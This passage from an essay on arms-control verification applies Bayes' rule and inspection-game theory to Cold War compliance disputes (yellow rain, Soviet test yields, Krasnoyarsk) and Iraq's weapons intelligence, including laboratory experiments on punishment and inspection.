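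A slightly less rigid belief has almost the same effect. If the suspicious government is 90 per cent sure that a violator would hide everything, and otherwise agrees about the 50 per cent, the ten searches lower its estimate only from 30 to 28 per cent. They mostly make it almost certain that any violation is perfectly hidden, so it will learn almost nothing from further searches.

Bayes' rule can be used to check such beliefs. A government's prior must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. With a 30 per cent prior and the standard system, there is a 32 per cent chance of an alarm, which would raise the probability of a violation to 89 per cent, and a 68 per cent chance of no alarm, which would lower it to 2 per cent. The weighted average is 30 per cent. A government that would move to 89 per cent after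 an alarm but stay at 30 per cent without one is contradicting itself, because its weighted average is 49 per cent. If a violator would hide everything, the government should treat any alarm as false.

### Twelve charges against the Soviet Union

On 10 March 1987 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance. The accompanying letter referred to "Soviet violations and probable violations" (Reagan Library, 1987). Two days later the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control, published a point-by-point reply. O'Neill counted twelve charges of actual or likely violations and compared the two documents to find what each dispute was about.

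| Source of the dispute | Charges |
|---|---|
| Facts | Mobile parts for missile defences; nuclear tests above 150 kilotons; failure to dismantle certain bombers; toxin weapons in Cambodia; chemical weapons in Afghanistan; a germ warfare plant at Sverdlovsk |
| Wording of the treaty | Whether a reloading system for defensive missiles was "rapid"; whether encrypting test data "impeded" verification |
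| Facts and wording | Whether the SS-25 missile could lift too much; whether an anti-aircraft missile had the "potential" to stop ballistic missiles |
| Terms of a secret understanding | Running air defences and missile defences at the same time |
| None: both called it a violation | The radar at Krasnoyarsk |

More monitoring could have helped with the factual disputes, but not with the dispute over what "rapid" meant. Soviet charges against the United States also involved both questions of fact and questions of interpretation. One charge concerned the conversion of more bombers to carry cruise missiles than the SALT II treaty allowed, which Washington openly acknowledged.

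The American charges also varied in strength. Reagan had approved most of the findings in February, in a secret directive that is now public as the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Six of them concerned the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against long-range missiles. In four of these he called the evidence ambiguous or insufficient, but in all six he added that Soviet activities suggested the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory. If officials use their suspicion of a nationwide defence to interpret each ambiguous radar test, and then cite the tests as support for that suspicion, they count their prior suspicion several times.

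Each camp could point to a history that supported its prior. Reagan cited a pattern of violations and Moscow's failure to correct them. His critics cited the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. According to *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, a 1986 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, a 1979 State Department review listed eight American and six Soviet complaints from the previous seven years, all of which the commission had resolved.

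### Yellow rain

*The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) dates the toxin charge to a speech in Berlin in September 1981, in which Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in South-East Asia with mycotoxins, which are poisons that fungi make. Refugees had described a yellow substance that fell from the sky and made people ill. The Soviet Union denied the charge, but the US administration put it in its first compliance report to Congress in 1984. The administration was still repeating it in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*).

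The American government had samples of leaves, rocks, blood and urine from the sites of the alleged attacks. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy* reported that some academic experts thought the samples held more mycotoxin than occurs naturally in Asia. But many also contained pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and Thomas Seeley, who studied bees, went to Thailand and found that local honey bees produced showers of droppings that closely resembled the yellow spots. A State Department official called their explanation "pure speculation" and said the government had plenty of other evidence.

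The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside. If the official account were true, according to the history of science magazine Distillations, the Soviet Union would have had to import tons of digested pollen from South-East Asia and send it back as a weapon, although pollen is a poor way to spread poison.

Meselson's team also found about as much mycotoxin on plants elsewhere in the region as on leaves with yellow spots, which removed most of the value of the chemical evidence. Suppose a laboratory would find toxin on 60 per cent of leaves after an attack. If it would find toxin on only 1 per cent of ordinary leaves, a positive sample has a likelihood ratio of 60 and raises a prior of 5 per cent to 76 per cent. If it would find toxin on 50 per cent of ordinary leaves, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 6 per cent. These percentages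 are invented, but the real dispute was largely about the false-alarm probability, the chance of finding toxin on ordinary leaves. Scientists can estimate it by sampling leaves from places where nobody has alleged an attack, which two governments with very different priors could have agreed to do.

In his 1987 directive, Reagan acknowledged that investigators had confirmed no attacks during 1986, although reports of attacks continued. He concluded that there was no basis for changing the finding about earlier years. The lack of confirmed attacks in 1986 is weak evidence about whether attacks occurred in 1981. But the continuing unconfirmed reports suggested that people could report attacks that had not happened, which made the earlier reports weaker evidence too.

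The Reagan administration had some grounds for its prior. The Soviet Union did have a secret biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, so people who dismissed every American charge on principle were wrong about that one. But a state is much more likely to make biological weapons than to spray toxins on villages in Laos, and assessing the yellow rain charge required a prior for the spraying.

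### Did the Soviet Union test above 150 kilotons?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries observed it from 1976, although the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Any test near the limit was easy to detect, so the only difficulty was measuring its size.

Seismologists measure an explosion's magnitude from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth, and convert it to a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that the American formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock in the upper mantle weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet sites weakens them much less, so a Soviet test produced a larger signal than an American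 test of the same yield. In 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska, where the rock also weakens the waves less.

American analysts therefore had to subtract a "bias correction" from Soviet magnitudes. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula for the yield Y in kilotons of a large test with P-wave magnitude m:

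log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. Their yield depends heavily on the correction.

| Correction subtracted from 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American value from 1977 | 350 kilotons |
| 0.35, a low estimate by seismologists | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for the Kazakh test site | 170 kilotons |

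Evernden and Marsh supported their value with several kinds of evidence. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the surface, are hardly affected by the hot rock. For 33 Soviet explosions, yields calculated from uncorrected P waves were three to four times those from Rayleigh waves, and the two methods agreed only with a correction of about 0.35 for the Arctic site and 0.45 for the Kazakh one. P-wave travel times also implied 0.45 for the Kazakh site. The CIA's estimates of Soviet warheads, which did not depend on seismology, fitted a correction of 0.35 to 0.4 for the Arctic site better than one of 0.2.

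The official figure of 0.2 dates from 1977, when the scientific panel that advised the Air Force's monitoring centre agreed that a correction was necessary but recommended only about half of what the data indicated, to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. An inspector who fears missing a violation can reasonably lower the threshold for action. The panel instead built its caution into the measurement, and later officials mistook that caution for evidence. Van der Vink and Paine blame this correction for the charges of "likely" violations that the government made from 1981 to 1990.

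Opponents of the treaty thought the correction was too large. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued in 1984 that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made apparent violations of about 300 kilotons count as compliant. The paper also pointed to a pattern of suspicious tests at one site in Kazakhstan. But a correction that is too small inflates the estimated yield of every test at the site, so fifty high readings provide little more evidence about the correction than one does.

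The official error also made weak alarms look strong. American experts put their method's uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If the Soviet Union tested at exactly the limit, half the estimates would be above it, so an estimate just over 150 kilotons was almost no evidence of a violation. Random error could easily explain an estimate of 170 kilotons, but was unlikely to produce one of 350. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine objected that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was as likely to be measured above 600.

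The seismic evidence left some doubt about Soviet compliance. Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, above the limit of 150. Evernden and Marsh expected some seismological detail to explain the excess, and a further correction of only about 0.05 would remove it. They also argued that testing at 175 kilotons would bring no technical advantage. Both had views on arms control, and Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against testing. But analysts at Livermore, which designed American nuclear weapons, had also found no evidence of cheating.

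Reagan's 1987 directive left the finding of a likely violation in place while the government reviewed its methods. When Congress asked the director of the US arms control agency in 1988 to explain the finding, he replied that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which was why it considered a violation likely. But the measurements are just as poor when a state complies as when it cheats, so their likelihood ratio is near 1, and his conclusion must have come almost entirely from his prior.

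The same year, each government measured one of the other's tests. An American system that measured the shock wave through a cable beside the bomb put the yield of a Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit. They were probably right, because they knew how their own bomb was designed, but they did not make the same allowance for measurement error when judging Soviet tests. In 1990, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the threshold.

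### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Reagan administration and the Arms Control Association, both American, agreed that the large radar under construction at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia violated the ABM Treaty. Moscow was not part of that consensus. The treaty restricted where a state could put such radars and which way they could face, so the evidence was a huge building that satellites could photograph repeatedly. Koch and colleagues note that when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, an illegal radar like this seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it.

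Evidence this strong outweighs a low prior. If the photographs had a likelihood ratio of 10,000, a prior of 1 per cent would rise to 99 per cent, and even a prior of 0.1 per cent would rise to 91 per cent. Supporters and critics of arms control could agree about the building without settling their differences about Soviet intentions.

Governments could still disagree about how much the violation mattered. Reagan saw the radar as a sign that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence, but photographs of one site could not prove that. According to Koch and colleagues, America's allies doubted that the violation was serious. The Soviet Union conceded only after years of American pressure and after Gorbachev had come to power.

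### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that they were seeing only part of its programmes because Iraq was hiding the rest. UN inspectors returned the following month. By mid-February 2003 they had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and had found no such weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. The United States and Britain invaded in March, and later searches found no stockpiles.

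Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had earlier studied intelligence failures for the CIA, examined the judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). He argued that analysts had relied heavily on their assumptions. Iraq had once had such weapons, had used them and had hidden them from inspectors. It had then put up with years of sanctions that it could apparently have ended by cooperating. The obvious explanation was that Saddam Hussein still had something to hide. Analysts interpreted ambiguous reports accordingly, and then took the reports as confirmation. In Jervis's view, they should have told policymakers that their conclusion rested more on its plausibility than on new evidence. He thought better analysis would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have reversed their judgement.

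A calculation with invented figures shows how that could happen. Suppose an analyst was 90 per cent sure in the autumn of 2002 that Iraq had the weapons, and thought that the inspections had an 80 per cent chance of finding them if they existed. The empty searches would then lower the probability to 64 per cent, so a violation would still be more likely than not. If the analyst expected good concealment and gave the inspectors a 10 per cent chance, the probability would fall only to 89 per cent.

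Other accounts put more blame on the analysts or the politicians they served. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the major judgements about Iraq's weapons were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports, and it blamed "group think". Jervis thought such inquiries were too quick to infer bad reasoning from a bad outcome. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued that the administration had already decided on war and that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome. Jervis answered that political pressure could not be the main cause, because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had also believed that Iraq had weapons.

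That answer is only partly convincing, because the services were not independent of each other. They shared the same history of Iraqi deceit and some of the same informants. One defector's story about mobile germ laboratories reached the Americans through German intelligence. The assumption about obstruction was also wrong, and collecting more reports of obstruction could not have exposed the error. American investigators concluded after the war that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. A state that had disarmed therefore had a reason to be evasive too, which made evasion much weaker evidence than it had seemed.

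### What could narrow the disagreement?

An inspector could publish the likelihood ratio of an alarm along with the prior that a reader would need in order to reach a given conclusion. For a desired probability q and a likelihood ratio L, the required prior odds are:

[q / (1 − q)] / L

| Conclusion | Prior needed after one standard alarm (ratio 19) | Prior needed after two independent alarms (ratio 361) |
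|---|---|---|
| 50% likely | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% likely | 32% | 2.4% |
| 95% likely | 50% | 5% |
| 99% likely | 84% | 22% |

Other governments could then compare the required prior with their own. A government that thought the state had a 10 per cent chance of cheating would see that a single standard alarm does not justify a claim of 90 per cent confidence. Publication would also have forced American officials to state and defend the correction of 0.2. Publication suits seismic data best, including the kind behind the American charge against China over 2020. Ratios for witnesses' stories or intercepted messages would be guesses, so a range would be more honest than a single figure.

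Secrecy is the main obstacle to resolving these disagreements. The constants in the American yield formula were classified, and van der Vink and Paine report that the government refused to release yields for six Soviet tests even though Moscow had given permission. A government might also not want to admit how high a prior probability of a violation its accusation requires.

Officials could instead record their priors before the evidence arrives, along with how likely they think an inspection is to find something if there is a violation and if there isn't. An official who gave the inspectors in Iraq an 80 per cent chance of success could not easily claim, once they had found nothing, that success had never been likely. O'Neill says that there are established methods for getting such probabilities from specialists, and that intelligence agencies use them without announcing the details. Recording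 a prior will not make a government that starts at 30 per cent agree with one that starts at 1 per cent, and officials who know how others will use the number may exaggerate it. But it does show whether two governments disagree about the state or about the evidence.

Someone should later compare these records with what happened. The US Senate made a similar review a condition of approving a later arms treaty. According to *Net Benefit Analysis of US/Soviet Arms Control*, the president had to list alleged and probable violations of earlier agreements, report how each case ended, and compare the military significance of the violations with that of the cases of compliance.

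An international body could also make the finding. Many countries depend on such bodies to monitor treaties, but the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that members sometimes disagree about what their own organisations can and should do. A body also needs a prior, stated or not. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* describes trust and "adequate" verification as subjective ideas that are central to the problem and that technology can barely address. They remain subjective when an international body makes the finding.

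The organisations that inspected Iraq described its compliance differently. Koch and colleagues report that the last head of the first UN inspection commission stressed Iraq's non-compliance, and that the head of its successor did so less. The head of the IAEA emphasised compliance. Koch and colleagues could not tell whether the three applied different standards or whether Iraq had been more open about its nuclear work than about its other weapons. The invasion went ahead although most UN members opposed it.

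An international or joint body is likely to be better at measuring error rates than judging intentions, particularly if it starts before anyone has made an accusation. For example, the protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. Because the United States had not ratified the treaty, the exchange did not take place until June 1988, after more than a decade of argument about the correction.

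## How does better detection change the base rate of cheating?

Officials who record a prior probability of cheating before the evidence arrives should base it partly on the verification system itself. The inspected state knows roughly how closely the inspector watches it. If the inspector installs more seismographs, cheating becomes riskier, and a government that would have cheated before may now comply. O'Neill calls it "myopic" to assume that the other side will keep behaving as it did under the old system.

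The earlier table of PPVs holds each prior fixed while the false-alarm probability falls from 5 to 0.1 per cent. Holding the prior fixed is reasonable in a clinic, but under a treaty, a base rate estimated from years of weak verification may be out of date as soon as verification improves.

### An inspection game

*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether another party keeps a rule that it may want to break. Several early versions date from the 1960s, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) points out that the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide what it has done, whereas an ordinary statistical test treats the data as given.

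Suppose that the inspector can only accuse or stay silent. As before, it loses 10 from a false accusation and 40 from a missed violation. The inspected state gains 10 from a violation that goes unpunished, loses 30 from a correct accusation, and loses 10 from a false one.

| | The inspector accuses | The inspector does not accuse |
|---|---|---|
| The state violates | State −30, inspector 0 | State +10, inspector −40 |
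| The state complies | State −10, inspector −10 | State 0, inspector 0 |

The inspector cannot see what the state has done and knows only whether the standard system has raised an alarm. If the inspector accuses after every alarm, a violator faces a 95 per cent chance of accusation and can expect to lose 28, while a complying state can expect to lose only 0.5, so the state complies. But if the state is sure to comply, every alarm is false and the inspector does better to ignore alarms. The state can then violate safely, which gives the inspector a reason to start accusing again.

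No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always wants to change. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Here it exists only in mixed strategies, where a player chooses at random with set probabilities. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, compare the situation to a penalty kick in football. A goalkeeper who always dives left will lose to a kicker who shoots right, so both have to be unpredictable.

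A player will randomize between two choices only if both have the same expected value, since otherwise the player would take the better one. Each side's probabilities must therefore make the other side indifferent between its choices.

### Why the PPV settles at the action threshold

An inspector who sometimes accuses after an alarm and sometimes doesn't must expect the same harm either way. This is true only when the probability of a violation after the alarm equals the action threshold. In equilibrium, then:

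PPV = F / (F + M)

With a false accusation (F) costing 10 and a missed violation (M) costing 40, the PPV is 20 per cent. The posterior odds are F/M, and dividing them by the likelihood ratio gives the equilibrium odds of cheating:

p / (1 − p) = (F / M) / (d / f)

In the standard example, the odds of cheating are 0.25/19, or 1 to 76, so the state cheats in about 1.3 per cent of cases. If it cheated more often, the inspector would accuse it after every alarm and the state would no longer gain from cheating, but if it cheated less often, the inspector would ignore alarms and the state could cheat safely.

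The inspector's own behaviour has to make the state indifferent. Let G be the state's gain from an unpunished violation, L its loss from a correct accusation and K its loss from a false one. The inspector accuses after a share r of alarms:

r = G / [d(G + L) − fK]

Here r is 10/37.5, or 27 per cent. A violator then faces a 25 per cent chance of an accusation, which is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

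Better sensors lower the amount of cheating and leave the PPV where it was. In the next table, the detection probability is 0.95 throughout.

| False-alarm probability | Cheating in equilibrium | Alarms in 10,000 cases | PPV | Accusations in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 617 | 20% | 165 |
| 1% | 0.26% | 125 | 20% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 0.026% | 12 | 20% | 3 |

Suppose an inspector cuts the false-alarm probability from 5 to 0.1 per cent but keeps the old prior of 1.3 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives a 93 per cent probability of a violation after an alarm. If the state has adjusted to the new system, the true figure is 20 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the prior describes the state's behaviour under the old system.

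The inspector's potential losses affect both the PPV and the amount of cheating. If the loss from a missed violation were 400 instead of 40, the PPV would be only 2.4 per cent, and cheating would fall to 0.13 per cent because the state would know that the inspector was ready to accuse on slight evidence. A query has a similar effect if the inspector loses little by making it. The query described earlier is worth making once a violation is 4.1 per cent likely, so the equilibrium PPV is 4.1 per cent, and cheating falls from 1.3 to 0.23 per cent. This assumes that a query by itself does the state no harm.

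The calculation applies only to violations that somebody chooses after weighing the risk. Suppose that 3 per cent of cases are violations whatever the inspector does, because clerks make mistakes or a government is determined to have a bomb. A standard alarm then has a PPV of 37 per cent. The inspector accuses after every alarm, and a state that does weigh the risk complies. Cutting the false-alarm probability to 1 per cent raises the PPV to 75 per cent, as it would for a medical test. The effect of better sensors on the PPV therefore depends on how many violators would respond to them.

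### Do governments really choose at random?

In O'Neill's version of the game, only the inspected state knows how strongly it wants to cheat. States whose temptation is above some cut-off cheat and the rest comply, so the model does not need the very odd assumption that a government decides at random whether to pursue a secret weapons programme. The equilibrium prior is the inspector's probability that the state's temptation is above the cut-off. Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) also analyses a treaty in which one side does not know the other's payoffs.

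O'Neill used this model to criticise American officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. One was Eugene Rostow, the director of the US arms control agency, who in 1981 promised provisions that would limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations. O'Neill compared two indicators that each give only a "guilty" or an "innocent" signal. His inspector values a treaty that both sides keep at 1, any accusation at 0 and a missed violation at −1. A false accusation and a missed violation are therefore each worse than the correct decision by 1, so the action threshold is 50 per cent. The inspected state gets 0 if it complies and is not accused, and −1 if it is accused. Its gain from undetected cheating is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

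| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| False-alarm probability | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cheating before any signal | 0.533 | 0.116 |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" signal | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" signal | 0.500 | 0.034 |

The improved indicator has lower false-alarm and missed-detection rates than the original, and it cuts cheating by more than three-quarters. Yet a "guilty" signal from it leaves the inspector completely unsure whether cheating occurred, while the same signal from the original indicator means that cheating is more likely than not.

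With the improved indicator, the inspector is indifferent between accusing and not accusing after a "guilty" signal. If it accused after every such signal, a cheater would face a 76 per cent chance of accusation. No state in the model would take that risk, so every "guilty" signal would be false. The inspector instead accuses after 61.7 per cent of "guilty" signals. The equilibrium odds of cheating are 1 divided by the likelihood ratio of 7.6, which corresponds to the probability of 0.116 in the table.

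The original indicator is too weak for that. If the inspector accused after every "guilty" signal and no others, a cheater would face only a 30 per cent chance of accusation, and 57 per cent of states would cheat. Cheating would then be 54 per cent likely even after an "innocent" signal, so the inspector would have reason to accuse after that signal too. In equilibrium, it accuses after every "guilty" signal and after 2.6 per cent of "innocent" ones. Because it is indifferent after an "innocent" signal, the posterior after that signal equals the threshold. The formula must therefore use the likelihood ratio for an "innocent" signal, 0.70/0.80, which gives prior odds of cheating of 8 to 7, or a prior of 0.533.

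O'Neill reports that the inspector's expected benefit rises from 0.727 to 0.891. Those figures equal the probability that the inspector makes no accusation, so they appear to be a mistake. The payoffs he states give benefits of 0 and 0.767, so the benefit still rises, and by more than he reported.

An official who judged the two systems by the quality of their alarms would choose the wrong one. The improved indicator is better because it deters some cheating and because the chance of cheating after an "innocent" signal is only 3 per cent, instead of 50 per cent.

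### A better indicator that brings more cheating

Better detection does not always reduce cheating. O'Neill's second example has the same kind of inspected state, but his results imply that the inspector considers missing a violation ten times as bad as making a false accusation. The inspector therefore acts when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
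|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| False-alarm probability | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Probability of cheating | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Chance that the inspector accuses a complying state | 0.238 | 0.103 |
| Chance that the inspector accuses a cheater | 0.467 | 0.462 |

With either indicator, the inspector accuses after every "guilty" signal and is indifferent between accusing and not accusing after an "innocent" one. An "innocent" signal from the improved indicator is stronger evidence of innocence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.6 instead of 0.7, so the inspector accuses after only 0.3 per cent of these signals, compared with 4.8 per cent before. This more than halves the false accusations, but it also makes the inspector slightly less likely to accuse a cheater, so a few more states cheat.

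O'Neill calls an indicator like the improved one "sluggish", meaning that it seldom signals "guilty" but is highly credible when it does. His example is a seismic network combined with a treaty right to drill for radioactivity whenever the network picks up a suspicious event. Drilling would remove nearly all the false alarms but could not reveal an explosion that the network had missed. A "hair-trigger" system is the opposite and suits an inspector who is quick to accuse.

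O'Neill's claim that both sides prefer the improved indicator is doubtful for the inspector. If the inspector accuses after every "guilty" signal and is indifferent between accusing and not accusing after an "innocent" one, it would expect the same payoff from accusing every time without looking at the evidence. With either indicator, it is barely better off than with none.

A small rise in the detection probability would have helped far more. If the improved indicator caught 50 per cent of cheaters instead of 46, accusing after every "guilty" signal would deter every state in the model, and the equilibrium rate of cheating would drop from 14 to about 2 per cent. Reducing false alarms was much more useful than detecting more violations when the prior was fixed, but detection can matter more when a state weighs its chances of being caught, up to the point where the threat of accusation is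 enough to deter it.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The size of the penalty, L, does not appear in the formula for the equilibrium odds of cheating. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, made this point about crime in general. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting the police as given, the way someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella treats the chance of rain, because the police respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis named the mistake of treating the two alike after Robinson Crusoe, who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

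In Tsebelis's game, drivers choose whether to speed and the police choose whether to enforce the limit. The police want to enforce it only if people are speeding. The equilibrium rate of speeding depends only on the police's payoffs. A higher fine makes drivers more careful at first, but the police then enforce the limit less often, and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for good behaviour have no lasting effect either, and he concluded that reducing violations requires changing the enforcers' incentives.

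The same is true of the treaty game. If the penalty for a violation rises from 30 to 90, the state still cheats in 1.3 per cent of cases, but the inspector accuses after 11 per cent of alarms instead of 27 per cent. Tsebelis also applied the argument to economic sanctions. If a sanction would hurt the target more than misbehaving would benefit it, a harsher sanction does not change how often the target misbehaves. If the sanction would hurt less than that, the target always misbehaves and the other side does not punish it.

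Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found several "paradoxes of information" in verification, among them that the better the technology, the less often governments will use it. This may be because better technology can deter cheating with fewer inspections. In the treaty game, a state gains 10 from an unpunished violation and loses 30 from a punished one, so it stops cheating once its risk of exposure exceeds 25 per cent. If visits always uncover violations, the inspector can create that risk by visiting in a quarter of cases. If visits uncover only half the violations, the inspector has to visit in half of cases.

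A 1978 review of deterrence research for the US National Academy of Sciences found that the studies could not confirm that penalties reduce crime. Tsebelis read this as indirect support for his theorem. The support is weak because the review found that the evidence could not rule out an effect either, and Rauhut and Junker cite later field studies that did find one.

His result also depends on evidence coming in a single grade. A real inspector often sees how large a discrepancy is and can accuse only when it passes a cut-off. If a thief takes three standard deviations of material from a nuclear plant, and the payoffs are those of the treaty game, the inspector must accuse 25 per cent of thieves to leave a thief indifferent, which puts the cut-off at 3.7 standard deviations. A reading exactly at the cut-off has a likelihood ratio of about 680 and leaves a 20 per cent probability of theft,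 so the equilibrium rate of theft is 0.037 per cent. If the penalty for theft doubles, the inspector needs to accuse only 14 per cent of thieves and can raise the cut-off to 4.1 standard deviations. The likelihood ratio there is about 2,200, and the rate of theft falls to 0.011 per cent. With graded evidence, harsher penalties do reduce cheating, even though both sides are fully rational.

In this case, the 20 per cent chance of being right applies only to an accusation at the cut-off. Accusations over larger discrepancies are more reliable, and with the original penalty about 44 per cent of all accusations are correct (the PPV).

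O'Neill proved a general result of the same kind. When the evidence varies continuously, making a violation harder to carry out reduces cheating and leads the inspector to demand stronger evidence. He had in mind a flash resembling a nuclear explosion that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979. Some people doubted that the flash came from a test, because the sea there was so rough. Others could reply that a tester might choose such an unlikely place to escape suspicion. In his model, the added difficulty of testing in rough water makes a test less likely.

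Rauhut and Junker mention another objection, from a 1990 reply to Tsebelis in which Bianco and colleagues suggested that the criminal might strike a deal with the inspector and refrain from crime. Police officers and passing drivers have little opportunity for this, but treaty partners deal with each other for decades, and each can threaten to leave if the other cheats. They may therefore be able to keep cheating below the level that the one-off game predicts.

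### Inspection games in the laboratory

Heiko Rauhut, a sociologist, tested the prediction about penalties at the University of Leipzig, with 196 people playing for money. They first earned money by answering quiz questions. The computer then made half of them "inspectees", who could steal from each other, and half inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to find out whether a particular inspectee had stolen, and received 10 if they had. The punishment for a thief was 6 points in 15 of the 30 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Some players started with the low punishment and the rest with the high one. The computer formed new groups of four every round, which left little room for the deals that Bianco and colleagues had in mind.

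In equilibrium, the rate of theft equals the cost of an inspection divided by the reward, which is 50 per cent whatever the punishment. The rate of inspection equals the thief's gain divided by the punishment, which is 83 per cent for the low punishment and 20 per cent for the high one. For the observed rates, the table gives the ranges that Rauhut and Junker report, which contain the middle half of the 15 rounds.

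| | Predicted | Observed, low punishment first | Observed, high punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Harsher punishment reduced inspections, as Tsebelis's argument implies, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. Rauhut (2006), in *Crime and Punishment*, estimated from the same experiment that the high punishment lowered theft by 21 percentage points and inspections by 15.

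Players on both sides could have earned more. With the low punishment, theft was common enough that inspectors would have profited from inspecting every time, but they inspected only about half the time. With the high punishment, inspections were frequent enough that stealing lost money on average, but inspectees still stole in 33 to 52 per cent of cases. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) found that people learn only slowly in such games.

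Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who made mistakes. Those who only misjudged how often others stole or inspected did not reproduce the results, but those whose whole decision was about half calculation and half random noise matched them well. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters crime because people are not fully strategic. They acknowledged that the simulation results depend on the kind of noise they chose. A model with an adjustable amount of noise can also fit many patterns.

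In a later experiment with 200 people, Rauhut (2015), *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, changed the inspectors' incentives instead. In theory, a bigger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave the rate of inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives as well as the other side's, whereas in equilibrium they would respond only to the other side's.

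These games differ from treaty verification in two ways. In the 2009 experiment, an inspector who paid always learned the truth, so nobody had to decide what to do about an alarm that might be false. Cheating was also common. The observed rates of theft lay within about 20 percentage points of the predicted 50 per cent, which is a tolerable error at that level, but much smaller errors matter for a treaty, where cheating is rare. If the predicted rate is 1.3 per cent and the real rate is one percentage point higher or lower, the PPV of a standard alarm is 31 or 5 per cent instead of 20. An inspector can use the game to predict the direction in which a better system will move the prior, but not to estimate the prior itself.

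## Why act on alarms if the threat of detection stops all cheating?

In the inspection game, the state cheats in 1.3 per cent of cases because neither side can bind itself in advance. The mathematician Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better if it can publicly commit, before any evidence arrives, to how it will respond. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus and colleagues consider it a natural fit for inspection games. With the right commitment, the state always complies. Every alarm is then false and the PPV is zero, but the inspector must keep acting on alarms because the state would cheat if it stopped.

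### The condition for deterrence

As before, G is the state's gain from an unpunished violation, L its loss from a correct accusation and K its loss from a false one. Suppose the inspector promises to accuse after a share r of alarms. A violator can then expect G − rd(G + L), and a complying state can expect −rfK. Complying is at least as good as violating when:

r[d(G + L) − fK] ≥ G

With the earlier payoffs (a gain of 10 and losses of 30 and 10) and the standard alarm, r must be at least 27 per cent, the same share as for an inspector without commitment. But an inspector without commitment will accuse only if some alarms are true, whereas one bound by a promise accuses even if all of them are false.

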